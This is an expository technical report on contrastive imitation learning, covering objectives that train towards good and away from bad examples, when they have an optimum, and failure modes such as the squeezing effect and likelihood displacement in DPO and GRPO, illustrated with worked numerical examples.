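# Contrastive imitation: training a policy towards good examples and away from bad ones

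## What contrastive imitation is and what it needs

Contrastive imitation trains a model on recorded examples of behaviour, some to copy and some to avoid. Training makes the model more likely to produce the first kind and less likely to produce the second. Researchers have used it on language models and robot controllers. Ordinary imitation uses only the good examples, and most of the practical argument about contrastive imitation is over whether the bad ones add anything.

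Suppose a customer asks a shop's customer-service assistant whether she can return a lamp without the receipt. Staff have gone through old conversations and labelled replies to similar requests as good or bad. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume only four replies are possible: A states the shop's real rule, B asks when she bought the lamp, C invents a refund policy, and D answers a different question. Staff have labelled A good and C bad. They haven't labelled B or D, although B would also be a good reply.

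### Probabilities, and how imitation moves them

The model under training is the policy, written π. Given a situation, it assigns a probability to each thing it could do. A neural network first computes a score for each option, called a logit, and then the softmax function exponentiates every logit and divides by the total. If the four replies start with logits 1, 1, 2 and 0, the exponentials are 2.72, 2.72, 7.39 and 1.00, which sum to 13.83, and the probabilities are 0.20, 0.20, 0.53 and 0.07. More than half of customers therefore get the third reply, which has the invented policy. Because the probabilities must sum to one, none can rise unless another falls.

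A real language model chooses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a reply has a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, its probability is about 0.000027. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, here about −10.5, which is called the log-likelihood of the reply. Values nearer zero mean a more probable reply. For the lamp, log π(A) is −1.63 and log π(C) is −0.63.

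Imitation by maximum likelihood adjusts the policy so that the log-likelihood of the good examples goes up. In robotics its usual name is behavioural cloning, which Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, describe as maximising the likelihood of expert actions. The gradient is simple enough to do by hand. As Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, write it, the push on each logit is one minus the current probability for the example itself, and minus the current probability for everything else. One step of size 1 on reply A gives:

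| Reply | Label | Before | Push on logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the real rule | good | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.45 |
| B, a useful question | none | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| C, an invented policy | bad, unused | 0.53 | −0.53 | 0.32 |
| D, off the point | none | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.07 |

C's probability fell a long way only because it started high. If B and C had swapped starting probabilities, B, the useful question, would have fallen further than C.

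### What the good examples leave unsaid

*Contrastive Estimation* (Smith and Eisner, 2005) describes training as pushing probability mass towards the examples, and points out that one must also consider "from where the mass is taken". Positive-only training, which discards the bad examples, leaves that to the starting probabilities and to how the network generalises.

This would do no harm with unlimited good examples and a perfectly flexible policy, because maximum likelihood would then end at π = p+, where p+ is the distribution of the good examples, and p+ gives C zero probability. Negatives help only because real training stops well short of that point. For example, the next customer asks about a kettle that someone gave her, and no one has sorted replies about kettles. The good examples include neither B nor C, and they don't show whether a reply is missing by accident or because staff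 would never want it.

Language models show this gap. Welleck and colleagues trained a Transformer (the standard language-model architecture) on human text by maximum likelihood, then had it continue passages by always choosing the most probable next token. On average, 43% of the n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens) in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The researchers mainly blame the likelihood objective, but say the architecture may also contribute.

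The same complaint comes up in robotics. According to *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), robots that learn mainly from successes often act unsafely in states the expert never visited. Training on failures would be the obvious remedy, but *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, finds that dataset builders frequently discard failures or label them only coarsely. The navigation method uses failures to estimate how well a situation is likely to turn out, but its policy imitates only successes. Even if failures carry useful information, that alone doesn't justify a negative term (the part of the objective that lowers their likelihood).

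### Two ways to measure the distance from good behaviour

Much of the literature states its objectives using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over draws from p. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q usually changes its value.

Suppose good replies are nearly all A or B, equally often, so p+ = (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01). We can compare a narrow policy that nearly always gives A, (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), with a broad one that picks uniformly at random, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

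| | KL(p+‖π), data first | KL(π‖p+), policy first |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow policy | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Broad policy | 0.60 | 1.27 |

Putting the policy first instead of the data reverses the ranking. With the data first, the measure heavily penalizes leaving out good replies, so the narrow policy does worse because it neglects B. With the policy first, it heavily penalizes replies that are rare in good data, so the random policy does worse because half its replies are C or D.

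Maximum likelihood belongs to the first column because maximising the average log-likelihood of data is the same as minimising KL(data‖model), as Hinton (2002) notes in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*. Hoang and colleagues work in the second column. They minimise KL(policy‖good) − α·KL(policy‖bad), with the divergences taken over how often the agent visits each pair of situation and action. The weight α, like λ elsewhere, sets how much the bad examples count relative to the good. Two methods can both be described as moving towards good data and away from bad while optimising quite different things, so the order of the arguments in the divergence is worth checking before comparing results.

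### Whose behaviour is in the piles

Examples are on-policy when the current policy produced them and off-policy when they came from anywhere else, including an earlier version of the same model. If we sample 1,000 replies from the assistant before training, about 534 will be C. Once training has lowered C's probability to 0.01, a new sample of 1,000 will contain about ten. The original sample still contains about 534, so training on it keeps correcting a fault that is mostly gone. The importance ratio measures this mismatch by dividing an example's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that produced it. For C, the ratio is 0.01/0.534, or about 0.02.

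Off-policy data can also miss important faults. Welleck and colleagues point out that a penalty applied only in contexts from the training text does not cover the unusual contexts that arise when the model generates its own text. They therefore added a second stage in which the model generates continuations and is penalised for repetition in them.

### Where the idea came from

Speech recognition was an early use of contrastive training. Maximum likelihood training teaches a recogniser to make each recording probable given its correct transcript, but ignores rival transcripts that might fit the sound better. Maximum mutual information estimation instead maximises the correct transcript's score as a fraction of the total score of all possible transcripts. Woodland and Povey's *Large Scale MMIE Training for Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition* traces this method to a 1986 proposal by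 Bahl and colleagues. If the correct transcript scores 0.02 and two rivals score 0.03 and 0.01, the fraction is 0.33. Halving the stronger rival's score raises the fraction to 0.44 without changing the correct transcript's score. The objective has an upper limit of one because the total includes the correct transcript. On 265 hours of telephone speech, the method cut the word error rate on a 1998 test set from 45.6% to 42.9%. Keeping training stable still required a careful choice of the smoothing constant in the update formula. If the constant was too small, a step might fail to improve the objective, and if it was too large, training was very slow.

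Structured prediction, the branch of machine learning that outputs whole sequences or trees, had its own version. The structured perceptron of 2002 predicts a sequence of grammatical tags for a sentence. If the prediction is wrong, the algorithm adds one to the weights of features that only the correct sequence has and subtracts one from the weights of those that only the wrong sequence has. If the prediction is right, the weights don't change, so the subtraction stops once the model no longer makes mistakes. Smith and Eisner applied the idea to unlabelled text. They altered copies of each observed sentence by deleting or swapping words, then trained the model to prefer the original to the copies.

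Hinton's contrastive divergence, despite its name, is somewhat less closely related to contrastive imitation. It trains a model of data by raising the log-probability of each real example and lowering that of a reconstruction, a slightly distorted copy that the model generates from the example. Nobody has judged these copies bad. As the model improves, they come to resemble the data, and the two halves of the update cancel. The quantity being minimised is a difference of two KL divergences, which Hinton shows can never be negative. Training away from a fixed set of bad replies has no such guarantee, because those replies do not come to resemble the good ones as the model improves.

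In robotics, this work began because people often can't supply a successful demonstration of a hard task. Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, treated a human's failed attempt as an example of what not to do. Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, added that failures also show roughly what the person was aiming for, and that the spread between attempts suggests how widely to search. Their "Donut" distribution subtracts one bell curve from another with the same centre. A one-dimensional example is twice a curve of width 2 minus a curve of width 1. At the failed action itself the result is 2 × 0.199 − 0.399 = 0, and two units away it is 0.242 − 0.054 = 0.188, so the robot avoids the failure and tries actions near it. If the widths are exchanged, the result three units out is 0.009 − 0.065, a negative probability, which is meaningless. Much of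 the formula's derivation is spent ruling out such cases. In their experiments, failures contained enough information to find successful movements, though they expected tasks with more dimensions to need further help from the user.

Later work combined good and bad demonstrations. In *Ergodic imitation* (2021), 24 participants each gave three good and three bad demonstrations of swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, and the bad demonstrations consistently improved learning. The method could also learn the task from bad demonstrations alone, though the paper describes this as impractical for most tasks.

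### The other meaning of "contrastive"

The word "contrastive" has a different meaning in contrastive representation learning, where a network maps inputs such as photographs to points in a space, and training brings similar inputs close together and moves different ones apart. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, dates that approach to Bromley and colleagues in 1993. It describes its own method, which imitates good trajectories and avoids bad ones, as similar in spirit. The similarity is loose, because a picture of a dog is a negative for a picture of a cat only because the two differ, and the network should still recognise dogs. Representation learning adjusts distances between points and involves no policy whose bad actions must become rare.

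### From two piles to a training run

Back at the shop, someone has to turn the sorted replies into a training run, and the objective comes first. With p− for the distribution of the bad examples, the simplest candidate is to maximise

(average of log π over p+) − λ × (average of log π over p−).

The next decision is how to bound the second term. Without a bound, the objective often has no optimum, because every hundredfold cut in π(C), such as from 0.01 to 0.0001, improves the objective by another 4.6λ. Unlikelihood training, the best-known early remedy, replaces the term with the penalty −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the unwanted token. This penalty shrinks to zero as p does.

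Even with a bounded objective, poorly chosen negatives can be no better than using none. When Smith and Eisner trained a part-of-speech tagger on 96,000 words of unlabelled text, using swapped neighbouring words as negatives gave 74.7% accuracy on ambiguous words. Deleted words gave 59.9%, slightly below the 60.9% of the standard method without negatives. They explain that deleting a word often does little damage to a sentence, so the model was learning to avoid sentences with little wrong with them. Labelling whole episodes causes a related problem, because a failed episode may contain many sensible decisions. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a dissertation on tutoring systems and clinical records, found that adding imperfect demonstrations hurt performance unless the method ranked them by quality. Islam then spread each episode's rank over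 its individual decisions.

Finally, the policy has to be tested against one trained on the same good examples without the bad ones, in situations that neither has met. Progress on the training examples is a poor guide. In an early run on 18 hours of speech, one pass of Woodland and Povey's contrastive training cut the error on the training recordings from 24.6% to 16.8%, but on held-out conversations only from 50.6% to 50.2%. By the fourth pass, the held-out error had risen to 50.9%, worse than that of the maximum-likelihood model the run started from.

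## Writing the objective and testing whether it has an optimum

The simplest objective takes the average of log π over the good examples and subtracts λ times its average over the bad ones. For a single situation, grouping the terms by action gives

J(π) = Σ c(a) log π(a), with c(a) = p+(a) − λp−(a),

where the sum runs over every action a open to the policy. Each action now has one coefficient. If it is positive, making the action more likely raises J, and if it is negative, making the action less likely raises J. Because p+ and p− each add up to 1, the coefficients add up to 1 − λ.

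Several research communities have arrived at this objective and given it different names. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) derives it from naive off-policy REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning update applied to old samples with rewards of +1 and −1. Researchers in machine unlearning, who try to remove particular training text from a model, reach it by combining gradient ascent on that text with an ordinary loss on the text they want to keep. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls it "unlikelihood", a name that normally refers to a different, bounded penalty. That paper left the objective out of its summarisation and dialogue comparisons because the trained models mostly produced meaningless text, which it attributes to the unconstrained minimisation of likelihood.

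### Finding λ when nobody set it

λ often doesn't appear in the training code. If someone pools 200 good examples with weight +1 and 800 bad examples with weight −1, then λ is 800/200 = 4.

Reinforcement-learning code usually subtracts a baseline from each reward, and the baseline changes λ. GRPO, a popular algorithm for language models, scores several responses to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) works out the weights for rewards of 0 and 1 without GRPO's further rescaling. With the average as the baseline, successes and failures carry equal total weight, so λ = 1. If half the responses succeed and the baseline is lowered from 0.5 to 0.4, the paper's formula gives λ = 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67.

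Papers also differ over which term they multiply by the weight λ. *AGPO* (2026) applies it to the positive term, so a λ of 0.1 in that paper is equivalent to 10 in this report when the sets of good and bad examples are the same size.

### The gradient

A softmax policy has log π(a) = z(a) − log Σ exp z(b), where z is the vector of logits. Substituting this into J gives

J = Σ c(a) z(a) − (1 − λ) log Σ exp z(b).

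The factor 1 − λ appears because the log of the total comes in once for every action, multiplied by that action's coefficient. The derivative of log Σ exp z(b) with respect to z(a) is π(a), so the push on each logit is

∂J/∂z(a) = p+(a) − λp−(a) − (1 − λ)π(a).

With λ = 0 this is p+ − π, the push of positive-only training.

In the lamp example, with A as the only good reply and C as the only bad one, the pushes on A, B, C and D at λ = 0.5 are +0.90, −0.10, −0.77 and −0.04. The useful question B is pushed down half as much as under positive-only training, because more of the downward push falls on C. Le Roux and colleagues find the same effect in general. Using both kinds of example shrinks the gradient on responses outside the sample, so the changes to the policy are more local, which is a good argument for using negatives.

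The problem appears once C has become rare. In positive-only training, the push on C is −π(C), which shrinks towards zero as C becomes less likely. With λ = 0.5, the push levels off at −0.5, even when C's probability is one in a million, because the set of negative examples is fixed.

### The test

For λ below 1, setting the gradient to zero leaves one candidate:

π*(a) = (p+(a) − λp−(a)) / (1 − λ).

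These numbers always add up to 1, but they needn't all be positive. A softmax with finite logits gives every action a positive probability, so the model can represent π* only if p+(a) > λp−(a) for every action. That is, λ must be smaller than the smallest ratio p+(a)/p−(a) among the actions that occur in the negatives, and every other action must occur in the positives.

When the test passes, π* maximises J. J then equals a constant minus (1 − λ)·KL(π*‖π), so maximising it means minimising the divergence from π*. Training is therefore equivalent to maximum likelihood with π* as the target distribution, which is the positive distribution minus a share of the negative one, rescaled to sum to 1.

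If one coefficient is negative, J has no upper limit. As that action's probability shrinks towards zero, with the other actions kept in fixed proportion to one another, its log-probability goes to minus infinity, and multiplying it by the negative coefficient gives a term that goes to plus infinity. The other actions' log-probabilities approach finite limits, so their terms cannot offset this increase.

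If the smallest coefficient is zero, J has an upper limit, but the policy can reach it only by giving the action with that coefficient zero probability, which would take an infinitely low logit. This happens in positive-only training for every action missing from the positive examples. People don't worry about it because the gradient that lowers the logit shrinks towards zero as the action's probability falls.

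For example, if three actions have p+ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and p− = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the ratios p+/p− are 6, 1 and 1/6, so the threshold is λ = 1/6.

| λ | Coefficients | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) |
| 0.1 | (0.59, 0.27, 0.04) | (0.656, 0.300, 0.044) |
| 1/6 | (0.583, 0.250, 0) | approached but never reached: (0.7, 0.3, 0) |
| 0.5 | (0.55, 0.15, −0.20) | none |

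At λ = 0.1, the negative examples have roughly the intended effect. They cut the third action's probability by more than half and shift the difference to the first action. The second action, which is equally common in the good and bad examples, stays at exactly 0.300. At λ = 0.5, the formula returns (1.1, 0.3, −0.4), which isn't a probability distribution. J has no maximum in this case, because every hundredfold cut in the third action's probability adds about 0.92 to J.

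Passing the test doesn't make the optimum a good policy. Suppose the first action is the best one, so the ideal policy always takes it. At λ = 0.1 the push at that policy is (−0.31, +0.27, +0.04), so training moves away from it. The plain objective neither weights each whole response by its importance ratio nor combines a KL penalty with a suitable baseline. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) show in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that, within a broad class, an update on old data has to do one or the other to leave the best policy where it is.

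### Why real data nearly always fail

Choosing λ is easy when there are only three actions and all of them appear in both the good and the bad examples. Suppose instead that a bad reply has 200 tokens, and that the source of bad replies gives each token probability 0.9 while the source of good replies gives each 0.8. The two sources differ little on each token, but the ratio of their probabilities for the whole reply is (0.8/0.9)^200, about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, and λ would have to be smaller than that for the objective to have an optimum. Training with such a small λ is practically the same as training on the good replies alone.

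The problem is worse with recorded data, because a given long bad reply almost never appears among the positives. When it is absent, its coefficient is −λp−(a), which is negative for any λ above zero.

The test still fails when it counts single tokens instead of whole replies. After a bad reply diverges from all the good ones, each later token follows a prefix that appears only in bad replies, so every coefficient at those positions is zero or negative.

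The test also applies to each situation separately, so a moderate average λ gives little assurance that training will be stable. Le Roux and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each grade-school maths problem. On a problem with 2 right answers and 14 wrong ones, weighting every answer equally gives λ = 7, whatever the overall λ is. About a third of their examples were negative, which puts the overall λ near 0.5, yet naive REINFORCE still collapsed after a good start.

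They reach a similar conclusion by considering the baseline. To guarantee stability in general, the baseline has to be as low as the lowest reward, and at that setting the negatives drop out of the objective.

This is partly due to the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. Up to a constant, maximising J is the same as minimising KL(p+‖π) − λ·KL(p−‖π), where the data distribution comes first in each divergence. The second divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability of any action in p− goes to zero. Hoang and colleagues put the policy first, so each action contributes π log(π/p−), which goes to zero along with π. Their objective therefore stays bounded on a finite set of actions, as long as p− gives every action nonzero probability.

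### Equal weights

At λ = 1 the π term drops out of the gradient, leaving p+ − p−, which does not depend on the policy. J is therefore linear in the logits and has no maximum unless the good and bad examples have identical distributions, in which case J is zero for every policy.

In the three-action example, the push is (0.5, 0, −0.5). Starting from equal probabilities, ten steps of size 1 bring the logits to (5, 0, −5) and the probabilities to about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. If training continues, the probability of the action with the largest coefficient approaches 1. The second action's probability approaches zero, even though that action made up 30% of the positives.

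The policy can settle on an action that isn't the best one. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three actions whose rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1. The policy that collected the data chose them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the average reward is 0.58. Subtracting this average from each reward and multiplying by the action's probability gives weights of −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042. The second action has the largest weight because it was common in the data, so the trained policy ends up choosing it and earns 0.8. Discarding the below-average action works better in this example than training away from it, because copying the other two in proportion to their weights gives them shares of 0.76 and 0.24, and the policy earns 0.85.

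GRPO uses equal weights by default, but it also clips its updates, so it stops pushing a token's probability once that probability has moved far enough. In one set of experiments, Yao and colleagues found that versions with clipping kept working on older data, while plain REINFORCE collapsed.

### A missing maximum, not many local ones

In the logits, J is a linear function minus (1 − λ) times log Σ exp z(b). Because log Σ exp z(b) is convex, J is concave for every λ up to 1 and has no inferior local maxima. A bad local optimum is therefore usually the wrong diagnosis when training goes wrong, though people often suspect one and try another random seed or a better optimiser. If the test fails, J has no optimum, and a better optimiser only moves the logits further out, faster.

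When λ is above 1, 1 − λ is negative and J is convex. The coefficients add up to a negative number, so at least one of them is negative and J is always unbounded above. The gradient can still be zero at some point. With λ = 10 in the three-action example, it is zero at (0.044, 0.300, 0.656), which is the minimum of J and has the same probabilities as the optimum at λ = 0.1, in reverse order. A zero gradient is therefore not evidence of success until someone has checked that λ is below 1.

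The analysis so far treats J as a function of the logits. A neural network computes the logits nonlinearly from its weights, so J needn't be concave in the weights. This can add difficulties, but J still has no maximum.

### Where training goes without an optimum

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient ascent on this objective makes the probabilities converge when the policy is a table, with a separate logit for every action in every situation. The paper states the result in terms of the baseline, and a baseline below the data's average reward corresponds to λ below 1. Each action's limiting probability is its coefficient minus τ, or zero if that is negative, divided by 1 − λ. The value of τ is the same for every action and makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three actions at λ = 0.5, τ is 0.1 and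 the limit is (0.9, 0.1, 0).

This policy chooses quite good actions. If the piles are equally large and each action is scored by the share of its occurrences labelled "good", the scores are 0.86, 0.50 and 0.14. The average score is 0.68 for the positive-only policy, 0.72 for the optimum at λ = 0.1, and 0.82 for the limit at λ = 0.5. Arnal and colleagues prove that for λ below 1, the limit's expected reward is never lower than that of the policy that produced the data. However, the limit policy is less varied. The second action's probability has fallen from 0.30 to 0.10, although the action is no more common in the negatives than in the positives, and it falls to zero once λ reaches about 0.58.

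The logits have no such limit. Near the end, each step of size 1 raises the first two logits by 0.1 and lowers the third by 0.2. This increases J by 0.06 per step while the probabilities barely move. When the policy is a table of logits, this is harmless however long training runs.

A neural network computes its logits for different prompts from shared weights. Arnal and colleagues point out that what the model learns from "Please solve 2 + 3 = ?" also applies to "Compute 2 + 3 = ?", and that without such sharing it could hardly learn anything from a few responses per prompt. But sharing also means that pushing endlessly against one bad response can disturb the weights behind good responses elsewhere. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a push arises in a simple linear classifier. After the model has stopped predicting an unwanted label, the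 gradient on that label's weights is still about as large as the input, so the negative term keeps pushing without slowing down.

Sharing parameters across situations can occasionally restore an optimum. Suppose a reply has coefficient −0.2 in one situation and +0.5 in another, and the network can't distinguish the two. The coefficients add up to +0.3, so the reply passes the test for the combined situation even though it failed in the first. This might happen with a small model, but I wouldn't expect it with a large language model, which can usually distinguish its training examples.

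### Stopping early

In practice, people usually stop training before the damage is serious. This sometimes produces a usable policy, but the objective no longer determines which one. The result depends on the starting point, the learning rate and the number of steps, so two people with the same data and the same λ can finish with quite different policies.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make a model forget 1% of a set of invented author biographies. Gradient ascent, both alone and combined with a loss on the retained text, worked best at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. They report that the best stopping time varied widely between tasks, with no pattern they could identify. In a smaller synthetic experiment, they had to choose a learning rate that kept gradient ascent stable for the planned 2,000 steps.

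A bound would still hold if training ran twice as long. A stopping time gives no such protection, and the same stopping time has to suit every example. In a tabular policy, the negative term pushes five times as hard on a bad response that appears five times among the negatives as on one that appears once. By the time the rare response has become unlikely enough, the common one has been pushed down much further than necessary.

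## How divergence unfolds and how to recognise it

Early stopping works only if you detect divergence before it becomes serious. This is hard because the bad examples usually keep becoming less likely, as intended, right up to the collapse. The damage appears first in unlabelled replies, and sometimes in the good examples.

### Why the push never fades

Taken alone, the negative term lowers log p, where p is the current probability of one unwanted token in one situation. Each gradient step pushes that token's logit down with force 1 − p, and pushes each other token's logit up with a force equal to that other token's probability. The downward force grows as the unwanted token becomes rarer, from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.99 at p = 0.01 and 0.999999 at p = one in a million, and levels off at 1.

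This happens because training lowers log p rather than p. If it lowered p, the force would be p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 0.01 when p is 0.01, and almost zero when p is one in a million. Drawing fresh negatives from the current policy has the same effect on average, because the token then appears in only a fraction p of the samples, whereas a fixed file of negatives keeps supplying it.

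### Where the probability goes

Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and the fourth is the negative. With a step size of 1, the first step adds 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09 to the first three logits and subtracts 0.99 from the fourth.

| Steps | Favourite | Second choice | Third choice | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
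| 3 | 0.949 | 0.038 | 0.013 | 0.00006 |
| 5 | 0.992 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.000001 |

The negative example starts with a probability of only 1%. In the first step it loses 0.8 percentage points, and the most likely answer gains 10.3. Nearly all of that gain comes from the second and third most likely answers, neither of which was labelled bad. After five steps the second most likely answer has fallen from 20% to 0.6%, so the policy now rarely produces it, even if it was a good answer.

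For a small step, a token gains probability only if its probability is above a threshold T. T is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens except the negative, minus p(1 − p), where p is the negative's probability. Here T is 0.538 − 0.010 = 0.53, so only the most probable token gains. The most probable token other than the negative is always above the threshold.

If the 0.70 token is the negative instead, T is −0.16 and all the other tokens gain probability. After one step, the probabilities are 0.595, 0.280, 0.113 and 0.012. Most people expect this from a negative example, and it happens when the policy is actually making the mistake.

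### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, called this the squeezing effect. They proved for a simple softmax classifier that the negative always loses probability and the most probable other option always gains. They also reported that the effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is already sharply peaked, as it usually is in a pretrained language model, and when the negative is already unlikely.

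The experiments used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss compares the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities with the same gap in a frozen copy of the model. Unlike plain gradient ascent, DPO makes smaller updates on a pair once the model's gap has widened relative to the frozen copy's.

They trained small models (0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters) on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including rephrasings that the model never saw in training. During DPO, every response they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the token the model rated most likely at each position in the preferred responses. The total for these top-rated tokens rose from −113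 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). This was a bigger rise than that of the preferred responses in ordinary positive-only training, from −130 to −90.

The tokens that were already most likely under the model needn't form a good response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why models trained this way sometimes repeat phrases.

Their remedy was to train the model, before DPO, to imitate the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, so that the rejected responses were no longer unlikely when DPO began to lower their probability. Before any DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons against the normal one, with ChatGPT as judge. After four epochs of DPO it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as judge. Both figures were lower after six epochs.

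Later work has mostly confirmed the mechanism. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced it in a simple softmax model without language, and *SPS* (2026) extended the argument from single tokens to whole sequences. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found the same effect in models that handle images and text, and traced it to negatives that the model could already reject easily. DPO reduces the gradient from these negatives, but often not enough to suppress their effect.

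The probability that a penalised token loses can also go to several tokens instead of a single winner. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) analyses the case where a few tokens share nearly all the probability and training penalises one of them. Most of what that token loses goes to the others in the group, and very little reaches the rest of the vocabulary.

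Negative gradients may also have benefits that these measurements don't capture. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated DPO's positive and negative parts. The negative part had no clear effect on what the model learned to produce on data like the training set, but it did affect behaviour on unfamiliar data later in training. The paper suggests this could help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised training.

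### Likelihood displacement

The squeezing effect depends on the negative being unlikely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied another cause of the same symptom, preferred and rejected responses that are too similar. They use the term likelihood displacement for any fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the training loss improves. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. If the log-probability of a good reply falls from −2 to −5 and that of a bad one from −2 to −10, the gap grows from 0 to 5, but the good reply becomes about 20 times less likely.

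Earlier papers had attributed the fall in the preferred answer's probability to limited model capacity or interference between many examples. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt gave a statement and asked the model whether it agreed. They first trained each model to give the preferred answer, then ran DPO on one preferred and one rejected word. The table gives the preferred word's probability before and after its largest fall, averaged over ten runs.

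| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |

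The first row is harmless, since a different spelling of "yes" is still the right answer. The other rows are more serious. Training a model to say "Sure" made "No" and "Never" more likely, and training one to say "No" made "Yes" more likely.

This happens because of how the model computes its logits. The model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a token's logit measures how well the hidden state lines up with that token's vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state along the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. When the two words are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with "No".

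A one-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each word's vector is a single number measuring how negative the word is, with "No" at 2, "Never" at 3 and "Yes" at −2, and fixed offsets set their starting probabilities at 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The direction "No" minus "Never" is 2 − 3 = −1, which points towards less negative words. If training moves the hidden state half a unit in that direction and leaves the word vectors alone, the logits change by −1, −1.5 and +1. The probability of "No" falls to 0.69 and that of "Never" to 0.02, while "Yes" rises to 0.28. The logit gap between "No" and "Never" has still widened, which lowers the loss.

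For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the hidden states at every token of the preferred response to get a vector H⁺, does the same for the rejected response to get H⁻, and computes

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − H⁺·H⁺.

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. Computing the score takes only one pass through the data before training starts. In one test, DPO was run separately on sets of 512 pairs taken from five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest. On the UltraFeedback preference data, sets with higher scores caused more damage in every model. Training on pairs with high scores made the preferred responses much less likely, while training on pairs with low scores made them more likely. The number of edits separating the two texts didn't predict the damage.

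Hidden states for different responses nearly always point in broadly similar directions, so a long rejected response tends to inflate the score by contributing more terms. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised version of the score when they filtered data.

### Training for refusals and getting fewer

The paper's most worrying experiment trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliance. Both models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, and a separate reward model picked the better one. In those cases, DPO trained the model towards one refusal and away from the other.

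Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drop was similar on test prompts. Nothing in the training data favoured helpfulness over safety, so a trade-off between the two can't explain the drop.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the fall, and so did adding a loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred responses. Filtering increased refusals more than the added loss did, but its benefit disappeared when more than about 15% of the pairs were kept.

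This result complicates the advice suggested by Ren and Sutherland's analysis, to draw negatives from the model itself so that they aren't already unlikely. Here the model had written both responses, and displacement still happened. It didn't happen when Razin and colleagues trained on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models. They attribute the difference to how distinct the two responses in each pair were. Drawing negatives from the current policy avoids the trouble caused by unlikely negatives, but can add to the trouble caused by similar pairs if the policy keeps writing near-copies.

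Likelihood displacement isn't always harmful. DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, so Razin and colleagues suggest that the displaced probability often goes to responses that are just as good.

### The same symptom in GRPO

In GRPO, a response's advantage is its reward minus the average for its group, usually divided by the spread of rewards in the group. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports a related behaviour in GRPO called "lazy" likelihood displacement, in which correct answers become less likely or barely more likely after training. This definition is looser than the one for DPO because it includes small gains, so the two papers' rates of displacement aren't comparable.

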